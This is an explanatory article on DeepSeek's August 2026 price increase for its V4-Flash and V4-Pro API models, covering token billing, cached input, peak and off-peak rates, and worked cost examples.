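# DeepSeek's August 2026 price increase for its V4 models

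## DeepSeek, its V4 models and how access is sold by the token

In August 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, raised the prices that software developers pay to use its V4 language models. On 6 August it warned on its developer pages of a "significant increase" but gave no figures. It published the new rates on 13 August, and they took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August (16:00 UTC on 16 August, which is why some Western reports give the earlier date). The company charges by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. Before the change, V4-Flash, the cheaper of the two models, cost $0.14 per million tokens of fresh text sent to it and $0.28 per million tokens of its replies, according to Investing.com's *DeepSeek warns of ‘significant’ price hike for its API services* (2026). The new price for replies was $1.32 per million tokens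 during Beijing working hours and half that at other times, Rai (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*.

### The company

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023. He had co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015, and by 2021 he was buying large numbers of Nvidia's graphics processors, the chips most AI models are trained and run on. High-Flyer reportedly had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. In April 2023 the fund announced a research group for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. Three months later the group became DeepSeek, a separate company that High-Flyer owned and funded. As late as 2024, DeepSeek said it was focused on research and had no immediate plans for commercialization.

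Most people outside the field first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with a free chat app. Within a week the app was the most downloaded free app in the US App Store, and on 27 January Nvidia's share price fell by more than a sixth. DeepSeek also gave away R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and has done the same with its main models since. Anyone can download these "open weights" and run the model without DeepSeek's help.

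DeepSeek is also known for being cheap. 刘 (2026) calls the company a "price butcher" in *DeepSeek不再白菜价？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai whose title means "Is DeepSeek no longer selling at cabbage prices?", a Chinese idiom for dirt cheap. Rai mentions talk of a DeepSeek "death zone", a range in which a model that costs more or does less has no market left. Shortly before the increase, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured what models cost per benchmark task, which is a fairer comparison than the price of a token because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. V4-Flash cost about $0.03 a task, compared with $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and about $0.86 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. DeepSeek could therefore multiply its prices several times over and still undercut some of its main competitors.

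### V4-Flash and V4-Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of the V4 series on 24 April 2026. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, the model runs a few of these experts, plus some shared ones that run every time. The parameters used for any one token are called "active". Flash has 13 billion active parameters, under 5 per cent of its total, and Pro has 49 billion, about 3 per cent. The machines must still keep all of the experts available, since the next token may need different ones.

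Both models can take in up to a million tokens at once. According to the pricing guide for Kimi, Moonshot's competing service, a token is three to four characters of ordinary English. Companies split text somewhat differently, but by that estimate a million tokens is about the length of *War and Peace*. Few requests come near this limit. It matters mostly for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps and reread their growing history at each step.

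By the time of the price increase, DeepSeek had replaced both previews with finished versions. V4-Flash-0731, named for its release date of 31 July, went first to API customers, and V4-Pro-0813 followed on the day of the price announcement. Developers did not have to change anything to get them. A request for "deepseek-v4-pro" went to the preview on 12 August, to the new version at the old price a day or so later, and to the new version at the new price from 17 August.

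The new versions were much better at agent work. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Flash went from 7.3 to 54.4 and Pro from 12.8 to 62.7, according to the model card for Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a repackaged copy of the model. The new Flash outscored the old Pro on all ten benchmarks listed there. These are DeepSeek's own measurements, and two of the ten tests are internal to the company, so the exact margins deserve some caution. The improvement still seems real, because The Standard's *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher* reports that Flash also beat the Pro preview in several independent tests.

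(The 14 in that headline is easy to misread. It compares the new peak price of Pro's output with the old price of Flash's. Before the increase Pro's output cost about three times as much as Flash's, $0.87 against $0.28, and afterwards the ratio was again three.)

Neither model had grown enough to explain a higher price. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) describes Flash-0731 as having the same architecture and size as the preview, with only the post-training redone. Post-training is the later stage in which a developer teaches a trained model how to answer and use tools. Pro-0813 also keeps its preview's structure, adding only a module for speculative decoding to make the model faster. In this technique, a small network guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses together. Developers who paid more after 17 August were therefore paying for a more capable model than the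 April one, but one that used roughly the same amount of computation per token.

### What a developer pays for

Developers reach the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to DeepSeek's servers and receive replies. DeepSeek counts the tokens in each request and reply and bills them at three prices.

Output, the text the model generates, costs the most. It includes the reasoning the model produces before its answer, so even a short reply can be expensive. With the August release, developers could set the reasoning level to low, high or max on both models. DeepSeek recommends low for simple tasks, high for everyday agent work and max for the hardest problems.

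Input, the text that the developer sends, has two prices because much of it is repeated during a conversation. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* guide calls the API "stateless", meaning that the server keeps no record of what a user said earlier. The developer's program must send the entire conversation again with each new message, and by the tenth message nearly all of the input is old. DeepSeek stores its processing of the old text for a while and charges far less for input when it can reuse that processing. It calls this cached input a "cache hit", and uncached input, which the model has to process afresh, a "cache miss".

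DeepSeek's *Context Caching* guide gives a short example. A program sends an instruction to be a helpful assistant, followed by a question about the capital of China. All of this is new, so it counts as uncached input. The model's reply, that the capital is Beijing, is output. DeepSeek stores the sequence at two points, the end of the question and the end of the reply. When the user then asks for the capital of the United States, the program sends the instruction, the first question, the reply and the new question, in that order. Everything up to the end of the reply matches what DeepSeek has stored, so it counts as cached input, and only the new question is uncached. DeepSeek therefore bills for the sentence about Beijing first as output, then as cached input in this turn and every later one.

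With sentences this short the sums are too small to see. Suppose instead that a program sends V4-Pro a 20,000-token report and a question of 100 tokens, gets an answer of 500 tokens with no reasoning, and then asks a second question of the same length and gets a second answer of the same length. Before 17 August Pro's uncached input cost $0.435 per million tokens and its output $0.87. 刘 gives the cached price as 0.025 yuan against 3 yuan for uncached input, a 120th part, which works out at about $0.0036. A thousand such conversations, each about a different report, would have cost this much:

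| | Tokens in each first request | Cost of 1,000 | Tokens in each second request | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0 | $0.00 | 20,600 | $0.07 |
| Uncached input | 20,100 | $8.74 | 100 | $0.04 |
| Output | 500 | $0.44 | 500 | $0.44 |
| Total | | $9.18 | | $0.55 |

The second request contains more text than the first but costs about a seventeenth as much. Without the cached price, it would have cost slightly more than the first. The price of cached input can therefore matter as much as the price of output for anyone who runs long conversations or agents. DeepSeek raised the cached price more than any other in August, twelvefold for Pro at peak hours.

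DeepSeek has billed cached input separately since August 2024, when it set the price at $0.014 per million tokens, a tenth of the $0.14 it charged for uncached input (DeepSeek, 2024). V4-Flash's uncached price was also $0.14 two years later. According to the company's records in 2024, customers who had not adapted their software saved over 50 per cent on average.

The discount applies only when the repeated text matches from the very first token. If a program puts the current time at the top of each request, nothing after it can match. Sending the same document twice is not always enough either. In a second example from the caching guide, a program sends a financial report three times with a different question after it each time. The second request gets no discount because DeepSeek stored the report and the first question as a single unit. The system then detects that the two requests begin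 alike and stores the shared part separately, so the third request is the first to get the discount. DeepSeek does not guarantee any particular hit rate. The cache takes seconds to build, and DeepSeek usually clears unused entries after a few hours to a few days. Each reply includes a count of cached and uncached tokens, so developers can see how many tokens were discounted.

According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide, reasoning from earlier turns is dropped from the conversation unless the model used a tool. Without tool use, the next turn's input stops matching the stored text right after the user's question, so the model's previous answer should count as uncached the first time it is sent back. If the model did use a tool, the developer has to send the reasoning back in all later turns. This makes the history longer but keeps it intact, so an agent's history should be mostly cached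 input.

### The app, the API and the weights

The price increase applied only to the API. DeepSeek's app and website are free, and 刘 notes that people could continue to use the new model there by choosing "Expert Mode". Developers and businesses that had built DeepSeek's models into their own products had to recalculate their costs.

The weights are also free, including those of the newest models. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a blog post of 12 August, Willison (2026) could find the new Pro only as a paid service and thought a release of the weights likely but unconfirmed. An update to the post then reported them on Hugging Face, the main public site for such files, at 1.7 trillion parameters and 893 gigabytes. NVIDIA's page for the model, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), gives the Hugging Face release date as 13 August and the size as 1.65 trillion parameters. The technical report gives 1.6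 trillion, and the difference is probably the speculative decoding module plus some rounding. The model is under the MIT License, which permits commercial use. The weights of V4-Flash-0731 are public too.

The weights are free, but DeepSeek's instructions for running Pro assume a server with four of Nvidia's GB300 processors, which is data-centre equipment. Most developers would rather pay someone else to run the model. A third-party host can download the weights, run them on its own machines and set its own price, and Nvidia was offering a trial service of this kind by 24 August. Resellers such as OpenRouter, where Willison first found the new Pro, pass a customer's request on to DeepSeek or to one of the hosts. DeepSeek's price increase on 17 August applied to its own API, and because the weights were already public, any competitor with enough hardware could sell the same model for less.

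## How V4 prices moved from April to the warning of August 6

The V4 prices that DeepSeek raised in August were less than four months old, and V4-Pro's had begun as a ten-day promotion.

### Launch prices and a weekend of cuts

When DeepSeek released the V4 previews on Friday 24 April, it charged $1.74 per million uncached input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for Pro, and $0.14 and $0.28 for Flash. Willison compared these prices with those of American companies the same day and found that Flash was the cheapest of the small models and Pro the cheapest of the large ones. Pro's output cost less than a third of what Google charged for Gemini 3.1 Pro ($12), but its uncached input was only 13 per cent cheaper than Google's ($2).

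Pro also cost about twelve times as much as Flash, although it uses less than four times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek attributed the higher price to "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026), a Reuters story. It expected Pro's price to fall sharply in the second half of the year, once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes, large clusters of Chinese-made AI chips, became available in quantity.

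On Saturday 25 April DeepSeek took 75 per cent off the price of Pro until 5 May, and on Sunday it cut the price of cached input to a tenth of its previous level for all its API models, as The Star's *China’s DeepSeek prices new V4 AI model at 97% below OpenAI’s GPT-5.5* (2026) reports. The cached-input cut was permanent from the start.

The two cuts compounded for cached Pro input. The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026) gives Pro's full input price as $0.145 per million tokens, which is far too low for uncached input but exactly fits cached input. Reducing that price to a tenth and then taking off 75 per cent gives $0.003625, the price DeepSeek charged from then until August. An agent that reread a 100,000-token history fifty times during a job would have used five million cached tokens, which would have cost about 73 cents on Friday and less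 than 2 cents on Sunday.

Flash got only the Sunday cut. Its cached input cost $0.0028 afterwards, so it must have cost about $0.028 at launch.

Pro's traffic on the reseller OpenRouter reached 13.6 billion tokens on 25 April, nearly four times the previous day's volume. Some of that growth would probably have come without a discount, since the model had only appeared the day before.

### The discount becomes the regular price

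DeepSeek later extended the Pro discount to 31 May. On 22 May, it announced that the discounted prices would be permanent (Zhang, *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, Yicai). Uncached input therefore still cost $0.435 and output $0.87 when the August increase came. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) compared the uncached input price with about $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $0.95 for Kimi.

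Some price-comparison sites missed the change. In *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, Zieminski (2026) found that one of them, BenchLM, still listed $1.74 and $3.48 under a date of 31 July. How large the August increase looks depends heavily on the starting price. Pro's new peak price for output, $3.96, was only 14 per cent above the launch price but more than four times what customers had been paying. For uncached input, even the new peak price of 9 yuan was below the launch price of 12 yuan. Much of the increase on Pro therefore reversed a discount. Flash had never had that discount, and its prices for uncached input and output rose well above any that DeepSeek had previously charged for the model.

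It is less clear why DeepSeek kept Pro so cheap in May. Zhang cites analysts who credited a design that needs less computing and memory for long texts, and who denied that DeepSeek was subsidising its customers. They also thought the company wanted to attract developers to its platform while others were raising prices. The design can explain how a low price was possible but not its timing, because the model had the same design on 24 April, when DeepSeek charged four times as much for it. A better supply of Huawei chips could have led to the lower price, but Reuters noted that DeepSeek did not disclose whether it had.

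### The spring price war

In late May much of the industry was instead raising prices. According to Zhang, Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud companies had raised API prices by as much as 463 per cent as computing became more expensive. Moonshot and Zhipu, two of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, had also charged more for their latest flagship models.

Xiaomi, the maker of phones and electric cars, matched DeepSeek's prices, according to Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026). In its *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026), the company permanently cut the API prices of its own models by up to 99 per cent from midnight on 27 May and stopped charging more for longer inputs.

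Xiaomi attributed its price cut to its engineers, who had reduced the movement of the KV cache, the stored processing that cached input reuses, to nearly a seventh of its former volume. Xiaomi could also store nearly five times as many tokens. Both changes make it cheaper to provide cached input, where DeepSeek had made its deepest price cut. But Xiaomi announced the same prices as DeepSeek five days after DeepSeek did, so competition surely mattered as much as engineering.

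The cut quickly brought in customers. Chang reported in *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China's cloud providers* that MiMo-V2.5 processed 1.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the seven days to 1 June, more than ten times as many as in the week before, and rose to sixth place there. The same day, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried a different approach with its M3 model, offering subscriptions from $7.24 to $69.28 a month alongside billing by the token.

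ByteDance and Tencent also followed DeepSeek's cut, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). In June Tencent Cloud lowered its prices for the V4 models it hosts by up to 97.5 per cent. DeepSeek's price for cached Pro input had fallen by the same percentage, from about 1 yuan at launch to 0.025 yuan after the April weekend, so Tencent had probably been selling V4 at the launch prices and was now catching up. A host has little choice but to match DeepSeek's cuts, since its customers can buy the same model from DeepSeek.

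The price war did not reach every model. Tencent Cloud raised its API fees twice during the year and Zhipu raised its fees three times, according to *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* (Xu, 2026).

### The plan to charge double in working hours

On Monday 29 June DeepSeek emailed its API customers about a surcharge that would double V4 prices from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. Prices at other times would stay the same. The aim was "better distribution of resources" and a more stable service. At peak hours, a million output tokens would cost 12 yuan instead of 6 for Pro, and 4 yuan instead of 2 for Flash. Prices for cached and uncached input would also double.

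The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) called the June plan DeepSeek's first time-of-day pricing, though the company had offered a night-time discount in 2025. From 17 August, DeepSeek's off-peak output prices, 13.5 yuan for Pro and 4.5 for Flash, were higher than the peak prices it had planned in June.

DeepSeek tied the surcharge to the official release of V4, which it then expected in mid-July, as TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026) reported on 30 June. Several news organisations later wrote as if both had happened on schedule. Xu and The Standard's *Deepseeks API to see significant price hike in near future* both refer to the introduction of peak pricing in mid-July. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) says DeepSeek introduced surcharges "in recent weeks". The Hong Kong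 China News Agency's (香港中通社) *DeepSeek計劃大幅上調API服務定價* (2026) describes the doubled price as in force on 6 August, on weekdays only.

They were almost certainly wrong. Zieminski read DeepSeek's pricing page at 20:14 Copenhagen time on 5 August (2:14 the next morning in Beijing), less than eight hours before news of the August warning broke. The page listed one price for each kind of token. DeepSeek wrote there that it "will soon adopt" peak pricing, from a date it had yet to announce. The planned peak hours applied every day, so the news agency's weekday rule did not match the plan either. DeepSeek did not exempt weekends until 23 August.

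Later reports agree with Zieminski. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) describes Pro's prices before the August increase as "flat rates" of 0.025, 3 and 6 yuan. CloudBase, a Tencent service that resells access to V4, told customers in its *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment* (2026) that it would introduce peak and off-peak prices on 17 August, following DeepSeek.

The official V4 release, which was supposed to start the surcharge, had also slipped past mid-July. Reporters who gave the July date had probably mistaken DeepSeek's schedule for what happened. Customers therefore first paid peak prices for V4 on 17 August, on top of a higher basic rate.

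### V4-Flash-0731 and the warning

DeepSeek released the finished Flash at 18:00 Beijing time on 31 July, according to a notice from Tencent Cloud (2026), which offered it at the same time. DeepSeek did not change the price. The new Flash was already ahead of the Pro preview, and it scored 25.2 on one test of agent work, against 25.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek公告：API服务将大幅涨价* (2026). For the next two weeks, DeepSeek's cheaper model was therefore also its better one for many agent jobs. The old preview was still widely used, and OpenRouter counted 7.22 trillion tokens for V4 Flash between 27 July and 2 August.

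DeepSeek posted a two-sentence warning on the morning of Thursday 6 August. Yicai (第一财经) reported it at 10:03 in *DeepSeek拟上调API服务定价* (2026). DeepSeek said it planned to raise its API prices "整体" (across the board) in the near future and expected the increase to be large. It asked customers to plan their use accordingly and said details would follow in a formal notice.

The words "across the board" meant that more was coming than the peak surcharge. TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek gave no new rates or starting date. DeepSeek also gave no reason and did not say whether the June surcharge would be added to the increase. *DeepSeek is preparing users for a big price hike* (Rao, 2026) treated the two as separate increases, but a week later DeepSeek introduced them together. Industry insiders told the Chinese news site The Paper that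 the increase might mean the finished V4-Pro was close, and DeepSeek released it on the day it published the new rates.

DeepSeek warned customers ten and a half days before the increase but did not publish the new rates for another week, so customers could not work out their costs until then. The rates came out on a Thursday and took effect the following Monday, which left one full working day in Beijing, Friday, to redo a budget or move to another supplier.

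Customers also could not lock in the old price by paying early. DeepSeek deducts each request from a customer's balance at the price in force that day, so money paid in before 17 August bought fewer tokens after the increase. Customers could save only by running jobs before then, and DeepSeek limited each account to 2,500 simultaneous requests for Flash and 500 for Pro. They could not switch to an older DeepSeek model either, because the company had retired the last of the old model names on 24 July and had been sending requests made under those names to V4-Flash since April.

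The table gives DeepSeek's prices in dollars per million tokens. The first two prices for Flash's cached input are calculated from the later price and the size of the cut.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Pro cached input | Pro uncached input | Pro output | Flash cached input | Flash uncached input | Flash output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Launch of the previews | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
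| 25 April | 75% discount on Pro | $0.03625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| 26 April | Cut of cached input to a tenth | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| 22 May | Notice making the Pro discount permanent | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| 29 June | Peak surcharge announced, not yet in force | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
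| 31 July | Release of V4-Flash-0731 | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| 6 August | Warning of a large increase | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| 16 August | Last day of the old prices (Beijing time) | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |

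## The new rates that began on August 17

DeepSeek published the new rates on the evening of Thursday 13 August, in a pop-up notice on its website that also announced the finished V4-Pro. The China Securities Journal (中国证券报) published the full list the same evening in *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026).

DeepSeek raised every price for both models and replaced each flat price with a peak and an off-peak rate. The peak hours were the ones it had planned in June, 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. At all other hours, customers paid half the peak rate. DeepSeek again gave better allocation of resources as its reason and encouraged customers to change when they ran their jobs, according to 刘.

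### The rate table

The new dollar prices below come from DeepSeek's price list, *Models & Pricing*, and the new yuan prices come from TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). The old dollar prices are those Zieminski checked on 5 August. The old yuan prices come from *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026), a report in the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报). All prices are per million tokens, and each multiple is the new dollar price divided by the old one.

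| | Old price | Off-peak | Multiple of old | Peak | Multiple of old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash cached input | $0.0028 (0.02 yuan) | $0.007 (0.05 yuan) | 2.5 | $0.014 (0.1 yuan) | 5.0 |
| Flash uncached input | $0.14 (1 yuan) | $0.22 (1.5 yuan) | 1.6 | $0.44 (3 yuan) | 3.1 |
| Flash output | $0.28 (2 yuan) | $0.66 (4.5 yuan) | 2.4 | $1.32 (9 yuan) | 4.7 |
| Pro cached input | $0.003625 (0.025 yuan) | $0.022 (0.15 yuan) | 6.1 | $0.044 (0.3 yuan) | 12.1 |
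| Pro uncached input | $0.435 (3 yuan) | $0.66 (4.5 yuan) | 1.5 | $1.32 (9 yuan) | 3.0 |
| Pro output | $0.87 (6 yuan) | $1.98 (13.5 yuan) | 2.3 | $3.96 (27 yuan) | 4.6 |

In yuan, uncached input rose to exactly 1.5 times the old price off-peak and 3 times at peak on both models, and output rose to 2.25 and 4.5 times. The dollar multiples are mostly a little higher, most noticeably on Flash, because DeepSeek's new dollar prices work out at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, while the old ones worked out at about 7.1 for Flash and 6.9 for Pro.

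By early September the price list also included an experimental version of Flash that accepts images, at the same rates as the regular version. DeepSeek bills each image as input tokens, and the number of tokens depends on the image's dimensions.

### Off-peak prices were also higher than before

In its English notice, DeepSeek (2026) called the change an "API pricing update" and noted that off-peak rates were 50 per cent lower than peak rates. Even the off-peak rates were well above the old prices for every kind of token. The smallest increase in the table was 50 per cent in yuan, for uncached input at off-peak hours, and off-peak output cost more than twice as much as before.

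DeepSeek's earlier time-of-day pricing was more favourable to customers. In February 2025 it began a night discount from 00:30 to 08:30 Beijing time, which halved the price of its V3 model and took 75 per cent off R1, according to 金融界. Customers paid the normal price at other times. DeepSeek's June plan would also have kept the old price outside working hours, but the rates that began on 17 August replaced it at all hours.

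Peak hours covered seven hours of each day. A customer whose usage was spread evenly around the clock would have paid an average of about $2.56 per million output tokens for Pro, nearly three times the old price of $0.87.

The peak periods run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, so how much of the working day they cover depends on where the customer is. In August, these were 21:00 to midnight and 2:00 to 6:00 in New York, so an office there that used the models only from nine to five paid off-peak rates all day. In Copenhagen, the second period ran from 8:00 to noon and covered most of the office morning. Chinese offices paid peak rates for nearly their whole working day.

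### Why the headlines differed

News reports gave very different figures for the same announcement. Rai wrote that peak pricing would raise DeepSeek's rates by more than four times. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report, and Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* has a similar figure in its title. All of these figures are based on the price of output at peak hours.

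Caixin Global reported increases of "as much as 1,100%". That figure is for Pro's cached input at peak hours, whose price rose from 0.025 yuan to 0.3 yuan. The new price is 12 times the old one, so the increase is 11 times the old price, or 1,100 per cent. 刘 gives both the 12 and the 11, and uses the 11 in the headline.

English speakers often blur this distinction. Engadget's "four times more" would literally mean five times the old price, but the article describes a fourfold price and gives the Pro output figures, where the new price is about 4.6 times the old one. 北京商报 used a third basis, the off-peak rates. The fivefold increase in its headline is again for Pro's cached input, which rose to six times its old price at off-peak hours.

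Each of these figures is correct for the item it describes, but none is the increase in a customer's bill. The 1,100 per cent increase applies to cached input, the cheapest item on Pro's list, which rose by about four cents per million tokens. Output rose by a much smaller percentage but by $3.09 per million tokens. Which increase added more to a bill depended on how many tokens of each kind the customer used, and agents can use a great many cached ones. In *DeepSeek再度宣布调价 周末不再区分峰谷计费*, a report for the Securities Times, 聂 (2026) called the change the largest single price increase DeepSeek had ever made.

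Rai, Engadget and PYMNTS gave the starting date as 16 August and the Chinese reports gave 17 August, because the new rates took effect at midnight in Beijing, which was noon on Sunday in New York. Off-peak rates applied for the first nine hours, until the first peak period began at 9:00 on Monday in Beijing, or Sunday evening in New York.

### Compared with the April launch prices

Customers who had used V4 since April had already seen some higher prices. This table shows the August rates as a percentage of the April 24 dollar prices.

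| | Launch price | August off-peak | August peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash cached input | $0.028 | 25% | 50% |
| Flash uncached input | $0.14 | 157% | 314% |
| Flash output | $0.28 | 236% | 471% |
| Pro cached input | $0.145 | 15% | 30% |
| Pro uncached input | $1.74 | 38% | 76% |
| Pro output | $3.48 | 57% | 114% |

(The launch price of Flash's cached input, which the size of the April cut implies, also appears in a contemporary price table by Super Jarvis, in *DeepSeek V4 Price*, a post on the developer site DEV Community.)

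Pro cost more than at launch only for output at peak hours. Flash's uncached input and output cost more than at launch at all hours, so customers who had chosen Flash for its low price had never paid such high rates for it before.

Pro's new peak price for cached input, 0.3 yuan, was less than a third of the 24 April launch price of about 1 yuan, but three times the reduced price of 0.1 yuan that replaced it two days later. DeepSeek treated the reduced price as the original when it made the Pro discount permanent in May, giving the model's original price range as 0.1 to 24 yuan, according to ARY News.

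For the August increase, DeepSeek drew up a new price list for Pro and Flash together. The yuan prices of uncached input and output rose by the same factors on both models. If DeepSeek had only withdrawn Pro's 75 per cent discount, all of Pro's prices would have quadrupled and Flash's would have stayed the same.

### One set of ratios for both models

The new list is very regular. All twelve yuan prices follow from the lowest, Flash's off-peak price of 0.05 yuan for cached input:

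- Uncached input costs 30 times as much as cached input, and output costs 90 times as much.
- Pro costs three times as much as Flash.
- The peak rate is double the off-peak rate.

For example, Pro's output at peak hours costs 0.05 × 90 × 3 × 2 = 27 yuan. (The dollar prices follow the same pattern except for small differences from rounding.)

Before the increase, Pro's uncached input and output already cost three times as much as Flash's in yuan, but after the two April cuts its cached input cost only a quarter more, 0.025 yuan against 0.02. In August DeepSeek made Pro's cached input three times as expensive as Flash's too, so Pro's cached input price rose twelvefold while Flash's rose fivefold.

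This gave developers of agents a stronger reason to choose Flash, the smaller model. For the agent that rereads a 100,000-token history fifty times, the rereading cost about 1.8 cents on Pro and 1.4 cents on Flash before 17 August, so developers had almost no reason to prefer Flash on that account. At the new peak rates it costs 22 cents on Pro and 7 cents on Flash. A job that can run overnight, at off-peak rates, can use Pro for 50 per cent more than Flash costs at peak hours, provided both models use the same number of tokens.

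The discount for reusing stored text also shrank. Cached input used to cost 1/120 as much as uncached input on Pro and 1/50 as much on Flash. It now costs 1/30 as much on both, a discount of about 97 per cent. That is still larger than the discount at launch, which the API software maker Apidog put at 80 to 90 per cent. DeepSeek has therefore reversed much, but not all, of its April price cut for cached input.

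On 17 August, the price of an output token also rose from two to three times that of an uncached input token on both models. Customers whose requests led to long answers or a lot of reasoning therefore had a larger percentage increase in costs than those who sent long new documents and asked for short summaries.

### Weekends and holidays

At first the peak hours applied seven days a week, but this lasted for only one Saturday. On the evening of that Saturday, 22 August, DeepSeek announced on its website that all of Saturday and Sunday would be off-peak from midnight, according to a 21:22 news flash from the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, *DeepSeek再次调价*, 2026). The rates and the weekday peak hours did not change. Usage before midnight stayed under the old rule, so DeepSeek did not refund the difference to customers who had already paid peak rates that Saturday.

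DeepSeek said the change would let customers plan weekend work without worrying about peak costs, according to The Standard. The company also said the change would help balance computing capacity and keep the service stable. This makes sense if the servers were less busy at weekends, because peak prices would then drive away work that DeepSeek had room for. By then, DeepSeek had charged the new rates for five working days and most of a Saturday.

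Peak hours fell from 49 to 35 a week because weekends no longer have any. A program that ran evenly all weekend would save about 23 per cent of its weekend bill, and one that ran evenly all week would save about 6 per cent overall. The Standard reports that developers could cut their weekend bills by half, but that is true only if all their weekend work ran in the former peak hours.

The weekend follows Beijing time, which affects users in America most. A developer in New York who starts a job at 22:00 on a Friday pays the off-peak rate, because it is already Saturday in Beijing. The same job at 22:00 on a Sunday costs twice as much, because it is already Monday morning there.

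China lengthens some public holidays by making people work on a nearby Saturday or Sunday, and it was unclear whether the new rule counted such days as weekends. On 20 September, a Sunday when many people in China had to work, DeepSeek said that working weekends and all public holidays would be off-peak, according to AI普瑞斯 (2026), in *DeepSeek摊牌了，中秋国庆十天全半价*, a column on the news site ifeng. This meant ten days at half price over the Mid-Autumn and National Day holidays, from 25 to 27 September and from 1 to 7 October. Four of those days were weekend days and would have been off-peak anyway, so the holiday rule removed six days of peak prices.

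## How much more a typical user pays

DeepSeek's prices rose by anything from 1.5 to 12 times in August, so the increase in a customer's bill depends on which tokens the customer uses, and when. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives the billing rule as the number of tokens times the price. With three kinds of token, that becomes:

bill = (cached input × cached rate) + (uncached input × uncached rate) + (output × output rate)

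Amounts are in millions of tokens, and rates are in dollars per million tokens. Developers can add up their own amounts from the token counts in the API's replies, which list cached input as "prompt_cache_hit_tokens" and uncached input as "prompt_cache_miss_tokens".

### Ten input tokens for each output token

To compare the prices of Chinese models, the bank JPMorgan assumes ten input tokens for every output token and a cache hit rate of 90 per cent, according to Wallstreetcn's *JPMorgan* (2026). A customer with that mix might use 9 million cached input tokens, 1 million uncached input tokens and 1 million output tokens. The bill would be:

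| | Flash old | Flash off-peak | Flash peak | Pro old | Pro off-peak | Pro peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million cached | $0.03 | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.03 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| 1 million uncached | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.44 | $0.44 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| 1 million output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |
| Total | $0.45 | $0.94 | $1.89 | $1.34 | $2.84 | $5.68 |
| Multiple of old total | | 2.1 | 4.2 | | 2.1 | 4.2 |

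A typical user's bill roughly doubles off-peak and quadruples at peak on both models. The twelvefold increase in Pro's cached input price has little effect on the total, because cached input makes up 82 per cent of the tokens but only 2 per cent of Pro's old bill and 7 per cent of the new one. Output accounts for about two-thirds of Pro's bill before and after the increase, so the total rises by nearly as much as the output price.

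Dividing Pro's totals by the 11 million tokens gives an average, or blended, price of $0.12 per million tokens before the increase and $0.26 or $0.52 after it. Artificial Analysis assumes a different mix, with seven cached and two uncached input tokens for each output token. Pro's blended price for that mix is $0.69 at peak rates, compared with $0.18 at the old prices. The peak price is therefore 3.9 times the old one, a slightly smaller increase than in JPMorgan's mix.

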